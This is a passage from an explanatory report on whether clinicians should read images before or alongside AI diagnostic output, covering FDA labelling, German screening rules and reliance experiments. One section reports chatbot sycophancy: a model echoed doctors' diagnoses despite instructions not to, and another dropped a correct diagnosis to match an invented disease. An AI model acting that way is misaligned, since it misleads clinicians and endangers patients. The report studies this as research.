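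MammoScreen 4, from the French company Therapixel, illustrates the market's move toward concurrent reading. The FDA cleared it in July 2025 as "a concurrent reading and reporting aid" for screening mammograms, according to wording reproduced by Innolitics. It belongs to a related device category, for software that both detects and scores findings. The program marks each suspicious finding and scores it from one to ten, and a practice can feed its output into the reporting system to produce a preliminary report. The labelling says that decisions about a patient should not rest solely on the program's analysis, which is a form of review rule, but it does not require clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing the output.

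Three reader studies supported the clearance, and in all of them radiologists separated cancers from healthy cases better with the software than without it. As with R2 Technology's device, the comparison was with unaided reading. The FDA has therefore authorised both reading first and concurrent use for mammography without requiring evidence of which is better.

Software that drafts reports would take radiology further from the 1998 routine. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a breakthrough designation to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai, an Australian company, announced in November that its report-drafting software had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).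 The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but does not permit it to sell the product. A sequential study would make little sense for such software, since a radiologist who has already written a report does not need a draft. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI.

### Pathology: software that waits for a diagnosis

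The clearest recent examples of second-reader approval are in pathology. In 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, software that finds the area of a digitised prostate biopsy most likely to contain cancer. In its announcement, the FDA described the pathologist reviewing that area further if the initial review had not identified it.

The agency relied on a study in which 16 pathologists examined 527 slide images, 171 with cancer and 356 without. Each pathologist assessed every slide once alone and once with the software. Detection of cancer on individual slides improved by 7.3% on average with the software, and readings of benign slides did not change. The study did not measure the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which usually depend on several biopsies. A pathologist who misses cancer on one slide may find it on another, so the benefit per patient could be smaller than the improvement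 per slide.

The authorisation of Paige Prostate, the first device of its type, created a category in which later products could use it as their point of comparison. The Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics used it this way for Galen Second Read, which the FDA cleared in January 2025. According to the company's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, a scanner digitises the slides and the software analyses them in the background. If the pathologist diagnoses the case as benign but the software rates a slide as likely to contain cancer, the software flags that slide for another review, with a heat map of the suspicious tissue. The reviewing pathologist can change the diagnosis, reject the flag or seek more information.

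Galen Second Read's purpose fixes the order of reading. The software re-examines cases "initially diagnosed as benign", so a pathologist has to make a diagnosis first. A laboratory that showed pathologists the heat map before they made a diagnosis would be using the software for a different task. Because the software re-examines only benign diagnoses, it can catch a missed cancer but not benign tissue wrongly diagnosed as malignant.

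In one study of this extra check, pathologists with the software identified 93.9% of cancerous slides, compared with 90.5% under standard practice, but specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Among the slides they had first called benign, they caught 36.3% of the cancers they had missed and wrongly changed their minds about 3.5% of the slides without cancer.

A separate study tested the software alone on 347 cases with an original benign diagnosis. The software flagged 81.0% of the slides that did contain cancer. It cleared 91.6% of the healthy slides but only 46.9% of the healthy cases, because a case contains many slides and one false flag sends the whole case back for review. A laboratory with a similar mix of cases would re-examine more than half of its correctly diagnosed benign cases.

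The gap between 81.0% and 36.3% is large. The two studies used different slides, and the cancers that pathologists missed in the second may also have been harder for the software to detect. Pathologists may also have rejected correct flags because they had already settled on a benign diagnosis. That would be anchoring on their own judgment, which is the weakness of clinician-first workflows. These figures cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

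### Whom the label binds

Labelling mainly restricts the company that sells the device. In the MammoScreen 4 letter, the FDA told Therapixel that a major change in the device's intended use would require a new notification, unless the agency had agreed to the change in advance. Selling the changed device without one would be illegal, as adulteration and misbranding. A company whose device is cleared for second reading therefore cannot advertise it to hospitals as a way to read faster with the marks already on the screen.

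Clinicians have much more freedom, because section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act preserves their authority to use a legally marketed device for a patient's condition within a legitimate professional relationship. An American radiologist who opens the marks on a second-reader device before looking at the mammogram is using the device off-label, meaning in a way its labelling does not cover. This generally breaks no FDA rule, though it might matter in a negligence claim. The reviews that describe the FDA as requiring radiologists to read first therefore overstate its power over individual doctors.

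This freedom has limits. In its *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology warns that labels sometimes describe the intended user vaguely, particularly where a hospital installs software across the whole organisation. People not trained to interpret images may then rely on the output, which the college thinks can go beyond what the FDA regards as the practice of medicine. A second-reader label means little for these users because they could not have read the image alone.

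Labelling can tell clinicians to read first, but a software lock can enforce that order by hiding the output until they save a reading. If the system stores both the first judgment and any revision, a hospital can also check how often clinicians changed their minds and whether they were right to. The early devices had weaker safeguards. The ImageChecker showed its marks when the radiologist activated them. Second Look's output was on a sheet of paper in a folder, and the radiologist had to choose to leave it there until after the first reading.

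Locks have practical problems. A radiologist in a hurry can enter "normal" after two seconds to make the marks appear, so a lock enforces the order of the steps but doesn't ensure a careful first judgment. The viewing software also has to detect when that judgment is complete. With Galen Second Read, pathologists may record the diagnosis in a separate laboratory system, so the two systems would have to exchange that information for a lock to work. If a manufacturer tested its product with a lock and later removed the lock, the change could affect the device's safety enough to require a new FDA review.

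Japan also fixes the order through approvals. Its health ministry approves a device for a stated purpose and method of use, and it has approved several image-detection programs as second readers, which doctors consult after reading the images themselves. These approvals are consistent with the regulatory hurdles that Fujioka and colleagues foresaw for AI-first breast imaging. But not all Japanese approvals put the clinician first. Japan has also approved software that marks possible polyps during a live colonoscopy, where marks shown only after the doctor had finished looking would appear after the camera had moved on.

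### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from the 510(k) process. The agency published the request that December in *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025). According to the American College of Radiology's summary, a manufacturer with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have released further products of those kinds without a new submission. For triage software, the earlier clearance would have had to be for triage too.

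The existing special controls would have stayed, including the duty to describe a reading protocol. Manufacturers would also have had to monitor performance after sale, put the instructions inside the software and supply only sites that trained their users. Those users would have had to be able to interpret images without the device. The main change affecting the order of reading would have been that the FDA no longer checked whether evidence supported the protocol on a product's label before the product went on sale.

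The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the petition. RSNA (2026) argued that radiology software can fail without anyone noticing, because the failures are missed findings and late diagnoses, and that a company's success with mammograms is weak evidence of how its next product will perform on lung nodules. The American College of Radiology reported similar worries among its members and listed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition. Its members also feared that hospitals would have to take over checking devices without being paid for it, which small practices could not afford.

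The FDA refused the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). Most of the comments opposed the proposal (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the letter as a final response. The agency's reasons included its experience with one product code. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission under that code that it eventually cleared, partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of those manufacturers had held earlier clearances.

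The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. When software marks a mass on a screening mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell whether the mark is right until the woman has had a biopsy. This uncertainty also matters for the order of reading, because a clinician who cannot verify an output right away has to decide how much to trust it.

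In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai has since endorsed a proposal that the FDA treat standalone tests, which measure the software's performance without any clinician, as the main proof of safety and effectiveness. The company calls multi-reader studies costly and often unlike real practice, and argues that they are unnecessary because clinicians routinely verify the software's output. The American College of Radiology wrote that reader studies might become less relevant if labels restricted these devices to people who can interpret images unaided.

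The complaint about cost is reasonable, and the FDA acknowledges that reading cases in a laboratory differs from clinical work. But a standalone test has no reader and therefore no order of reading, so a manufacturer could write "second reader" or "concurrent" on the label without having tried either. Harrison.ai also assumes that clinicians check the output properly, which people who worry about automation bias doubt.

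## How do screening programmes, payers and hospitals fix the order?

Germany's breast screening programme requires two doctors to read every mammogram, so software cannot clear mammograms alone, despite Vara's European certificate. The provision on reading does not mention AI, but under it a programme can use software only in addition to the two doctors, not in place of one.

### Two doctors for every German mammogram

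G-BA, the committee that decides what Germany's public health insurers cover, sets the requirement in section 16 of its cancer screening directive, *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026). The two doctors must work independently, which the directive defines as reading without knowing each other's finding and in a separate place or at a separate time. If they still disagree after the consensus conference, the doctor who heads the screening unit decides, under a contract clause reproduced by KVN, the association of public-insurance doctors in Lower Saxony.

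The directive requires two doctors to look at the images of the woman with the small, ragged mass, but it doesn't specify when they see any AI output. It would allow an alert after each reading, marks that stay on the screen throughout, or a draft report that each doctor checks against the images.

The rule also protects the doctors' independence only in part, because it bars each from knowing what the other found but lets both look at the same software output first. If the software tags a mammogram as normal and both doctors then search a little less carefully, they can both miss a mass. Double reading helps most when the two doctors make different mistakes, and seeing the same output first could make their mistakes more alike.

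### Why radiation law decides who reads

The two-reader rule also has a basis in radiation protection law. German law prohibits using radiation to screen healthy people for diseases such as cancer unless an ordinance permits it. Everyone screened bears some radiation risk, but only those whose cancer is found early benefit. Poor reading would reduce that benefit without reducing the risk, so the permission comes with conditions on who interprets the images.

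The *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2018) of the Bundesministerium für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit, the environment ministry, sets those conditions for breast screening. As issued, the ordinance requires two qualified persons to read the images independently. Each must normally read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year. If one of them is in their first year and reads fewer, a third person must also read the images.

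Before AI could replace one of the two readers, several bodies would have to act:

1. The G-BA would have to amend section 16, including the consensus conference, which assumes two reading doctors. It would also need a substitute for the checks on human readers, who assess a set of test cases every year and receive regular figures on their false alarms and missed cancers.
2. Doctors' and insurers' representatives would have to amend their national contract. Landesärztekammer Hessen, the medical chamber in Hesse, describes the head of each unit as organising double reading under section 10 of that contract.
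3. The environment ministry might have to amend the ordinance. The ordinance treats its own conditions as met when screening follows the current version of the G-BA's directive, so a new directive might be enough. But the directive names the ordinance as one of the programme's foundations, and a cautious government would change both.

Cutting human readings from two per woman to one would also make it harder for doctors to meet the minimum of 5,000 women a year. A unit that screens 20,000 women produces 40,000 readings under double reading, enough for eight doctors to qualify, but only four could qualify under single reading. Some units would have to let experienced readers go or persuade the G-BA to lower the minimum.

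Change is easier where the two-reader rule comes only from an agreement. QuaMaDi, a German quality scheme for mammograms outside the screening programme, had a second, independent radiologist assess every mammogram. Since July 2025 it has also allowed AI for the second reading, according to AOK (2025), a public health insurer.

### Sweden and the UK

Sweden and the UK also built breast screening around two readers, but their rules leave more room for change. Swedish regions run their own programmes and have been able to depart from the traditional use of two human readers. In the MASAI trial, most mammograms in the AI group were read by only one radiologist. Capio S:t Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, went further in 2023 and replaced one of its two radiologists with software in routine screening. A German screening unit could not adopt either arrangement.

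In the UK, double reading is a standard of the NHS screening programme. British radiation rules separately require a recorded clinical evaluation of each medical exposure, which is usually interpreted to mean that a person must be responsible for it. This suggests that the law requires at least one human reader. The NHS could probably drop the second reader without new legislation, but it does not appear to have done so by late 2026. The UK National Screening Committee advises on such changes, and much of the evidence should come from EDITH, a trial that the government announced in February 2025 with a target of nearly 700,000 women.

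### Lung screening and an order rule in law

German radiation law sets the order in which radiologists review lung screening scans and use detection software, while the AI laws of California, Texas and the EU have no such rule. Germany prohibited CT screening of smokers without symptoms until July 2024, when the environment ministry's *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (BMUV, 2024) lifted the ban. Section 5 requires a radiologist to review each scan "first without and then making use of" the software, in the ministry's unofficial translation. The ordinance never uses the term AI, but it defines the software as a program that helps doctors review CT scans by analysing the image data, which covers current AI products.

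If the first radiologist finds something that needs early follow-up or diagnosis, a second radiologist from an institution specialising in lung cancer reads the scan independently, also first without the software and then with it. The two then assess the scan together. If the first radiologist still considers the scan normal after using the software, nobody else has to read it.

The ministry (BMUV) explains in its *Bekanntmachung der Begründung zur Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024) that the doctor reads the scan first so that the software doesn't influence the reading. The software then marks suspicious areas for a second look, so that doctor and software make up for each other's errors. The ministry considered this combination good enough to do without a second radiologist for normal scans, which saves scarce staff.

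The order matters more here than in breast screening. The second radiologist sees only scans that the first found suspicious, and so can correct false alarms but not missed cancers. Only the first radiologist and the program guard against a missed cancer. If that radiologist merely followed the program, the program would be the only safeguard.

But the ministry's reasons for section 5 cite no study that compares this order with concurrent reading. Doctors and software miss different things, which is a reason to use both. It is a reason to read unaided first only if seeing the marks early would weaken the doctor's own search, which the ministry assumed. The ministry also expected the order to add little time, estimating that the first radiologist's reading takes about five minutes of a doctor's time both with and without software.

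Some German states objected to the draft, but not to the order of steps it set. In comments published by BMUV, Berlin reported that radiologists with IT experience saw many arguments against making the software compulsory, and Schleswig-Holstein raised the same objection. The ministry kept the requirement.

The table compares what the two German programmes permit. A device's intended use may be narrower.

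| Arrangement | Breast screening | Lung screening |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician-first | Permitted | Required |
| Concurrent | Permitted | Prohibited |
| AI-first | Permitted if two doctors still read | Prohibited |
| AI sets the number of readers | Never fewer than two | Never fewer than one, and two for suspicious scans |
| No clinician reads | Prohibited | Prohibited |

It would be hard to find out whether radiologists judge the scan before they see the software's analysis. The ordinance requires the software to store its analysis, but neither the ordinance nor the G-BA's directive requires the radiologist to save the unaided judgment separately. Practices must submit quarterly reports with the numbers of people examined and suspicious findings. These reports do not record how often the software changed a radiologist's mind, so they cannot show whether the first reading was careful or took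 place at all. The authorities do check the software. Arbeitsschutz NRW, the workplace safety authority in North Rhine-Westphalia, asks for proof that it is an approved medical device whose intended use includes low-dose CT.

### When the fee depends on the order

Lung screening became a benefit of German public health insurance on 1 April 2026. Erweiterter Bewertungsausschuss' *Beschluss des Erweiterten Bewertungsausschusses nach § 87 Abs. 4 SGB V* (2026), the decision that set the fees, allows doctors to bill for the service only if they meet all the conditions in the directive and the ordinance, including the reading order. The committee's explanation repeats this requirement for both radiologists, as does the guidance for doctors in KBV's *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung mit Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie bei starken Raucherinnen und Rauchern* (2026).

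The trade publication AuntMinnieEurope gives the fees as €95.04 for the screening examination with its first reading and €49.56 for the second reading. On a strict interpretation, a radiologist who opens the software's marks before looking at the scan has not earned the €95.04. Practices must submit quarterly reports to be paid, but an insurer would struggle to prove from them that a radiologist looked at the marks first. To help detect implausible billing, the fee schedule also assigns each examination eight minutes, so 60 examinations would fill an eight-hour day. This check might catch a radiologist who claims an impossible number of scans, but it would not detect whether the software's marks were opened too early.

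None of the eight new fees pays for the software separately. A practice has to provide the software to qualify for payment, but it cannot bill for the software's work in place of a radiologist's. Paying for AI only as a supplement to a doctor's reading would have a similar effect. Suppose an insurer paid €50 for a doctor's reading and €5 more if the doctor also used AI. A clinic that dropped the doctor's reading would lose both payments, so it would have a financial reason to keep the doctor even if the law allowed AI to read alone.

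German breast screening restricts payment to approved readers. KVN's application form, *Antrag gemäß der Anlage 9.2 BMV-Ärzte*, covers permission both to read screening mammograms and to bill for reading them. If the G-BA allowed software to replace the second doctor, someone would still have to decide whether to keep the second reading fee and who could claim it.

### Professional advice and hospital policies

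Professional societies mostly describe the possible orders without requiring one. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, explains that manufacturers had validated most commercial products for concurrent or second-reader use. It states that AI was not yet licensed for clinical work as a first reader, where the radiologist checks only the AI's results, but this was in early 2023, before Vara's certificate. The guide's checklist for departments includes training data, European approval, costs and user training, but not the order of reading.

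The guide gives reasons a hospital could use to justify a clinician-first policy. Gleeson and colleagues worry that younger radiologists on call will use AI as a first reader, outside its intended use, and base their reports on its results. If their basic training has become too weak, they may be unable to challenge a wrong output. Gleeson and colleagues propose teaching traditional radiology and leaving the final decision on the report to the radiologist. They also note that second-reader software meets resistance partly because experienced radiologists already find most lung nodules and regard sorting through false marks as a "time-thief".

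The American College of Radiology and the UK's Royal College of Radiologists publish advice on selecting, testing and monitoring AI. Neither appears to require an unaided first reading as a general rule.

Published hospital policies that require clinicians to read first are also hard to find. Hospitals seldom publish their internal protocols, so some may well have such policies, but there is little public evidence that they are common or of the reasons hospitals give for them. The German lung ordinance is much better documented, with a binding text, stated reasons and a fee that depends on compliance.

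## Why might the order change the accuracy of a diagnosis?

When Germany's environment ministry required radiologists to read lung scans before seeing the software's marks, it assumed that the marks would otherwise influence them. A radiologist who sees the marks early may accept a wrong one, but may also accept a correct one that they would have dismissed after making up their mind. The more accurate order depends on how often each of these happens and how often the software is right.

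### What an unaided first judgment protects

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output limits how much clinicians anchor on it. Outside medicine, for example, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when the summaries came first and were negative. When people had already read the reviews, the summary often didn't change their opinion.

Reading an image before seeing the AI output also helps keep a clinician's errors different from the software's. Suppose a radiologist tends to overlook masses near the edge of the image, while the software tends to miss masses in dense tissue. If they work separately, each can find some of the masses the other misses. If the radiologist looks mainly where the software has put marks, the radiologist will tend to miss the masses in dense tissue too.

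The third benefit is a record of the clinician's initial decision. In a concurrent workflow, a final diagnosis that matches the AI's could mean that the clinician changed their mind or that they would have agreed anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that researchers need the initial decision to know which happened. They also see an ethical difference between a person misled by bad advice and one who would have got the case wrong alone.

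### How going first can backfire

Clinicians may stick with their first answer. *Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several psychological reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision. They don't want to waste effort already spent, they look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they feel uncomfortable when new evidence contradicts their choice. Reversals also tend to bring more regret, even when they improve the outcome. Reopening a finished case takes mental effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

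If writing down a diagnosis makes clinicians more confident in it, a clinician-first rule could make them more likely to dismiss correct AI advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who were more confident in their own planning ability relied less on the AI's advice.

Judging a case both before and after seeing the AI's output can also take longer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who made their own diagnosis first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues found no extra time in a study of veterinary radiologists. But small delays matter more in screening,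 where ten extra seconds on each of 300 mammograms would add 50 minutes.

Chatbots may also repeat the clinician's own diagnoses. In the same trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system had instructions to disregard those answers while forming its own. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 of the cases. When the doctor had gone first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. This was an unplanned analysis of a small sample, but the gap is very large.

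Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) defines the clinical form as a model abandoning a correct diagnosis to match a user's wrong suggestion. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026), a model abandoned its correct diagnosis within one conversational turn because a simulated patient believed in an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome". A hospital can avoid the problem by giving the model the clinician's answer only after the model has finished its analysis. Software that analyses only the images, as in the German breast screening study, never receives that answer.

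### A thousand cases

To see how these effects combine in a simplified case, suppose 1,000 patients each need a yes-or-no diagnosis. Working alone, the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning the clinician is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is right. Both are then right in 720 cases, only the AI in 180, only the clinician in 80, and neither in 20.

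When the two agree, the diagnosis stands, including in the 20 cases where both are wrong. The order therefore matters only in the 260 disagreements, and because the answer is yes or no, exactly one of the two is right in each. Let *a* be the share of the AI's correct corrections that the clinician accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong ones. The number of correct diagnoses is:

720 + 180*a* + 80(1 − *b*)

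Suppose that in a clinician-first workflow *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, because the clinician tends to stay with their first answer, and that in a concurrent workflow *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.4. These values are illustrative assumptions. In the concurrent workflow, the clinician's "own" answer is the one they would have given without the software. The table also shows the result if the AI is right in only 70% of cases.

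| Out of 1,000 cases | AI right in 90% | AI right in 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 560 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 140 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 240 |
| Neither right | 20 | 60 |
| **Correct, clinician-first** | **864** | **832** |
| **Correct, concurrent** | **894** | **802** |

Concurrent use produces 30 more correct diagnoses than judging first with the better AI, but 30 fewer with the worse one, which makes it barely better than the clinician alone, who gets 800 right. The calculation assumes that clinicians accept advice from both systems at the same rates. They could do so if software became less accurate at a hospital with different scanners and nobody noticed.

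With the 90% AI, both workflows also do worse than the AI alone, which gets 900 cases right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a human improves on the AI only if they correct more errors than they introduce. In the concurrent workflow, the clinician rightly rejects the AI's answer in 48 cases and wrongly rejects it in 54, so the pair gets six fewer cases right than the AI alone. In the clinician-first workflow, the figures are 72 and 108. A clinician who resolved every disagreement correctly would get 980 right, so the clinician's separate knowledge is valuable, but neither workflow uses it well.

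The example also assumes that clinicians' first reading is as accurate when they expect software output afterward as when they have no software. The Second Look study showed that this may not be true. If clinicians relaxed because they expected help, and their unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, the clinician-first total with the better AI would drop from 864 to about 832.

### The break-even condition

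Moving from clinician-first to concurrent use raises both *a* and *b* in this example. The rise in *a* gains correct diagnoses where only the AI is right, and the rise in *b* loses them where only the clinician is right. Concurrent use is therefore better when:

(cases where only the AI is right) ÷ (cases where only the clinician is right) > (rise in *b*) ÷ (rise in *a*)

In the example, *a* and *b* both rise by 0.3, so the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is above 1 whenever the AI is more accurate than the clinician. The two workflows therefore break even when the AI matches the clinician's 80% accuracy, and both then give 848 correct diagnoses.

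If the errors are independent, the left-hand side equals the AI's odds of being right divided by the clinician's. An AI that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and the clinician's odds are 4 to 1, so the ratio is 2.25. If seeing the output early made clinicians so much less critical that *b* rose twice as much as *a*, the AI would need odds of at least 8 to 1, or about 89% accuracy, to justify concurrent use. If *b* rose three times as much, it would need just over 92%. So an AI can be more accurate than the clinician and still do more good when the clinician judges first.

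The condition gives all errors equal weight, which is wrong for most diagnoses. A missed cancer, for example, usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan. A hospital would need to apply the condition separately to diseased patients, using sensitivity, and to healthy patients, using specificity, and then weigh the results. If software is more sensitive than its users but less specific, and *a* and *b* rise equally in both groups, clinicians who use it concurrently will find more disease but also raise more false alarms.

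### When both make the same mistakes

The assumption that radiologists and software make independent errors is probably false. A faint mass in dense tissue is hard for both to detect, so their errors will often coincide.

Suppose the clinician and the AI keep their accuracies of 80% and 90% but are both wrong in 60 cases instead of 20. Both are then right in 760 cases, only the AI in 140 and only the clinician in 40. The number of correct diagnoses falls from 864 to 852 in the clinician-first order and from 894 to 882 in the concurrent order. Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion in either order because the clinician has no disagreement to signal a mistake.

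Shared errors also shift the break-even point. The ratio of cases where only the AI is right to cases where only the clinician is right rises from 2.25 to 3.5. If *b* rose three times as much as *a*, clinician-first would be better with independent errors, but concurrent use would be better with shared errors. In the extreme case, where the clinician is wrong whenever the AI is, the clinician cannot correct any of the AI's errors and should accept every correction it offers. If the clinician is more accurate than the AI, shared errors instead strengthen the case for the clinician going first.

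A clinician-first workflow is therefore justified only if clinicians' unaided judgments are right in a useful number of cases where the AI is wrong. A hospital can find this out only by recording those judgments.

When a chatbot echoes the clinician, their errors overlap more. If it switched to the clinician's answer in half of the disagreements, the clinician-first total would be 832 correct diagnoses instead of 864. The AI would then add 32 correct diagnoses to the unaided clinician's total instead of 64.

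### What research on advice-taking adds

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before computers gave it. In their standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, a person decides, receives advice and then makes a final decision, as in a clinician-first workflow. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it as widely used in AI research too. Because people decide before they see the advice, the experiment is good for measuring *a* and *b* under that order, but it can't show what they would have done if they had seen the advice at the start.

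Schemmer and colleagues' two measures correspond to *a* and 1 − *b*. In their experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI gave no explanations, *a* was about 0.30 and *b* about 0.28, so participants accepted bad corrections almost as often as good ones. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, *a* rose to 0.39 while *b* hardly changed. A change like that improves accuracy without a trade-off, and the order stayed the same.

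Other changes mainly affect how often people follow the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The richer displays made people follow the advice more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Across the experiment, participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. If the order of reading works the same way, a clinician-first rule that lowers *b* will also lower *a*.

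An experiment on making people think before they accept advice fits this pattern. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they either decided before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to request it.

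On questions where the AI got the answer wrong, participants found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 27% with the forcing designs and only 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Across all questions, the forcing designs did no better than immediate display (57% and 56%). They must therefore have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages gives 67% for the forcing designs and 72% for immediate display on those questions.

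Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. Their experiment therefore supports making people think, but it doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay or a button. The participants were laypeople choosing from about ten ingredients, and trained radiologists may use advice differently.

A careful clinician can still accept wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. A clinician who can't tell the AI's good corrections from its bad ones accepts both at the same rate, so *a* equals *b*. The total with the 90% AI is then 800 + 100*a*, which is highest when the clinician accepts everything. A clinician-first rule would lower accuracy here by encouraging the clinician to keep answers that are more often wrong than the AI's. The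 case for going first is stronger when the AI's errors follow a pattern that clinicians can recognise, such as mistaking a surgical scar for a tumour.

### AI as gatekeeper or second opinion

Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, built a mathematical model in which anchoring depends on the order. When the AI is a second opinion, a specialist examines every patient before seeing the AI's result. When it is a gatekeeper, the AI screens every patient first, and only those with a positive result go on to the specialist. The model therefore compares clinician-first use with a form of AI triage, not with concurrent use.

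In the model, the first diagnosis is the anchor. If the second one disagrees, the specialist compares the probability that only the second is right with the probability that only the first is right. If the second diagnosis is at least as likely to be right, the specialist always accepts it. If it is less likely, the specialist accepts it with a probability equal to its probability divided by that of the first.

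The same two findings can lead to different diagnoses depending on their order. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of glaucoma, the specialist detects 60% of cases, and the AI correctly clears 90% of healthy people. The specialist finds nothing, but the AI reports disease. The probability that the patient has glaucoma and the specialist missed it is 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.04, while the probability that the patient is healthy and the AI raised a false alarm is 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09. If the specialist went first, they accept the AI's warning with a probability of 0.04 ÷ 0.09, or 44%. If the AI went first, the specialist's all-clear comes second and is the more likely diagnosis, so the final diagnosis is never glaucoma.

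Dai and Singh prove that, in their model, using the AI as a second opinion misses no more disease than using it as a gatekeeper, but causes at least as much unnecessary treatment. (They state this trade-off the other way round in their concluding section, but their abstract and proofs support this version.) Under certain conditions, the gatekeeper is therefore better for low-risk patients and the second opinion for high-risk ones. For some patients in between, using no AI is best, because anchoring does more harm than the extra information does good. That range can be narrow. In one example, where a missed diagnosis is counted as three times as harmful as unnecessary treatment, it covers only patients with a risk between 31% and 35%.

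These results give some support to clinician-first use for high-risk patients, but part of the benefit comes from having a specialist examine everyone, which a concurrent workflow would also do. The model also assumes that the specialist and the AI err independently, and that specialists never keep a first diagnosis that is less likely to be right than the second. The psychology suggests that real clinicians are less open-minded, and those who cling to their first answer would gain less from the AI's second opinion than the model predicts.

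## What do experiments comparing the orders show?

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output tend to keep it. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues showed how strong this tendency can be, in an early experiment that varied the order with trained specialists instead of laypeople. Most studies of medical AI only compare clinicians with and without the software, so they can't test a rule about order.

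### Radiologists who kept their first answers

The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 findings were present. The software estimated the likelihood of every finding and put a red triangle next to those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists could see this output while they examined the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal it.

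The clinician-first group revised 70 of its 10,560 assessments. When clinicians' first answer differed from the software's, they changed it about 5% of the time. When clinicians revise this rarely, the results are almost the same as without the software.

The software influenced the concurrent group more. Fogliato and colleagues measured this by comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold. The software's estimates for these were almost identical, but it marked only those above the threshold with a triangle. Radiologists in the concurrent group, who saw the triangles from the start, reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. In the clinician-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%. The difference between the groups came mostly from less urgent findings. When the software flagged a critical finding, one that needs immediate care,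 the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%).

This influence made little difference to accuracy, which was 91% in the concurrent group and 90% in the clinician-first group. The software alone scored 94%. These figures look high because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The share of reported findings that were actually present is more informative. It was 42% in the concurrent group, 39% in the clinician-first group and 52% for the software. The standard error was about three points for each group, so the difference between the two orders could easily be chance.

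On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the concurrent group was more accurate when the software was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). If taken at face value, these figures mean that concurrent use gives higher overall accuracy when the software is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this software easily exceeded that rate. But these differences are also small compared with their standard errors.

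The experiment has other weaknesses. Before starting, the researchers estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the anchoring effect they expected. They also chose X-rays on which experts had disagreed and took the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements.

Radiologists in the concurrent group also agreed with each other more than those in the clinician-first group did (0.55 versus 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the worry that two doctors who see the same output will make the same mistakes. But when radiologists in the concurrent group disagreed with the software, they were more likely to want a colleague's opinion.

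### Wrong advice, early and late

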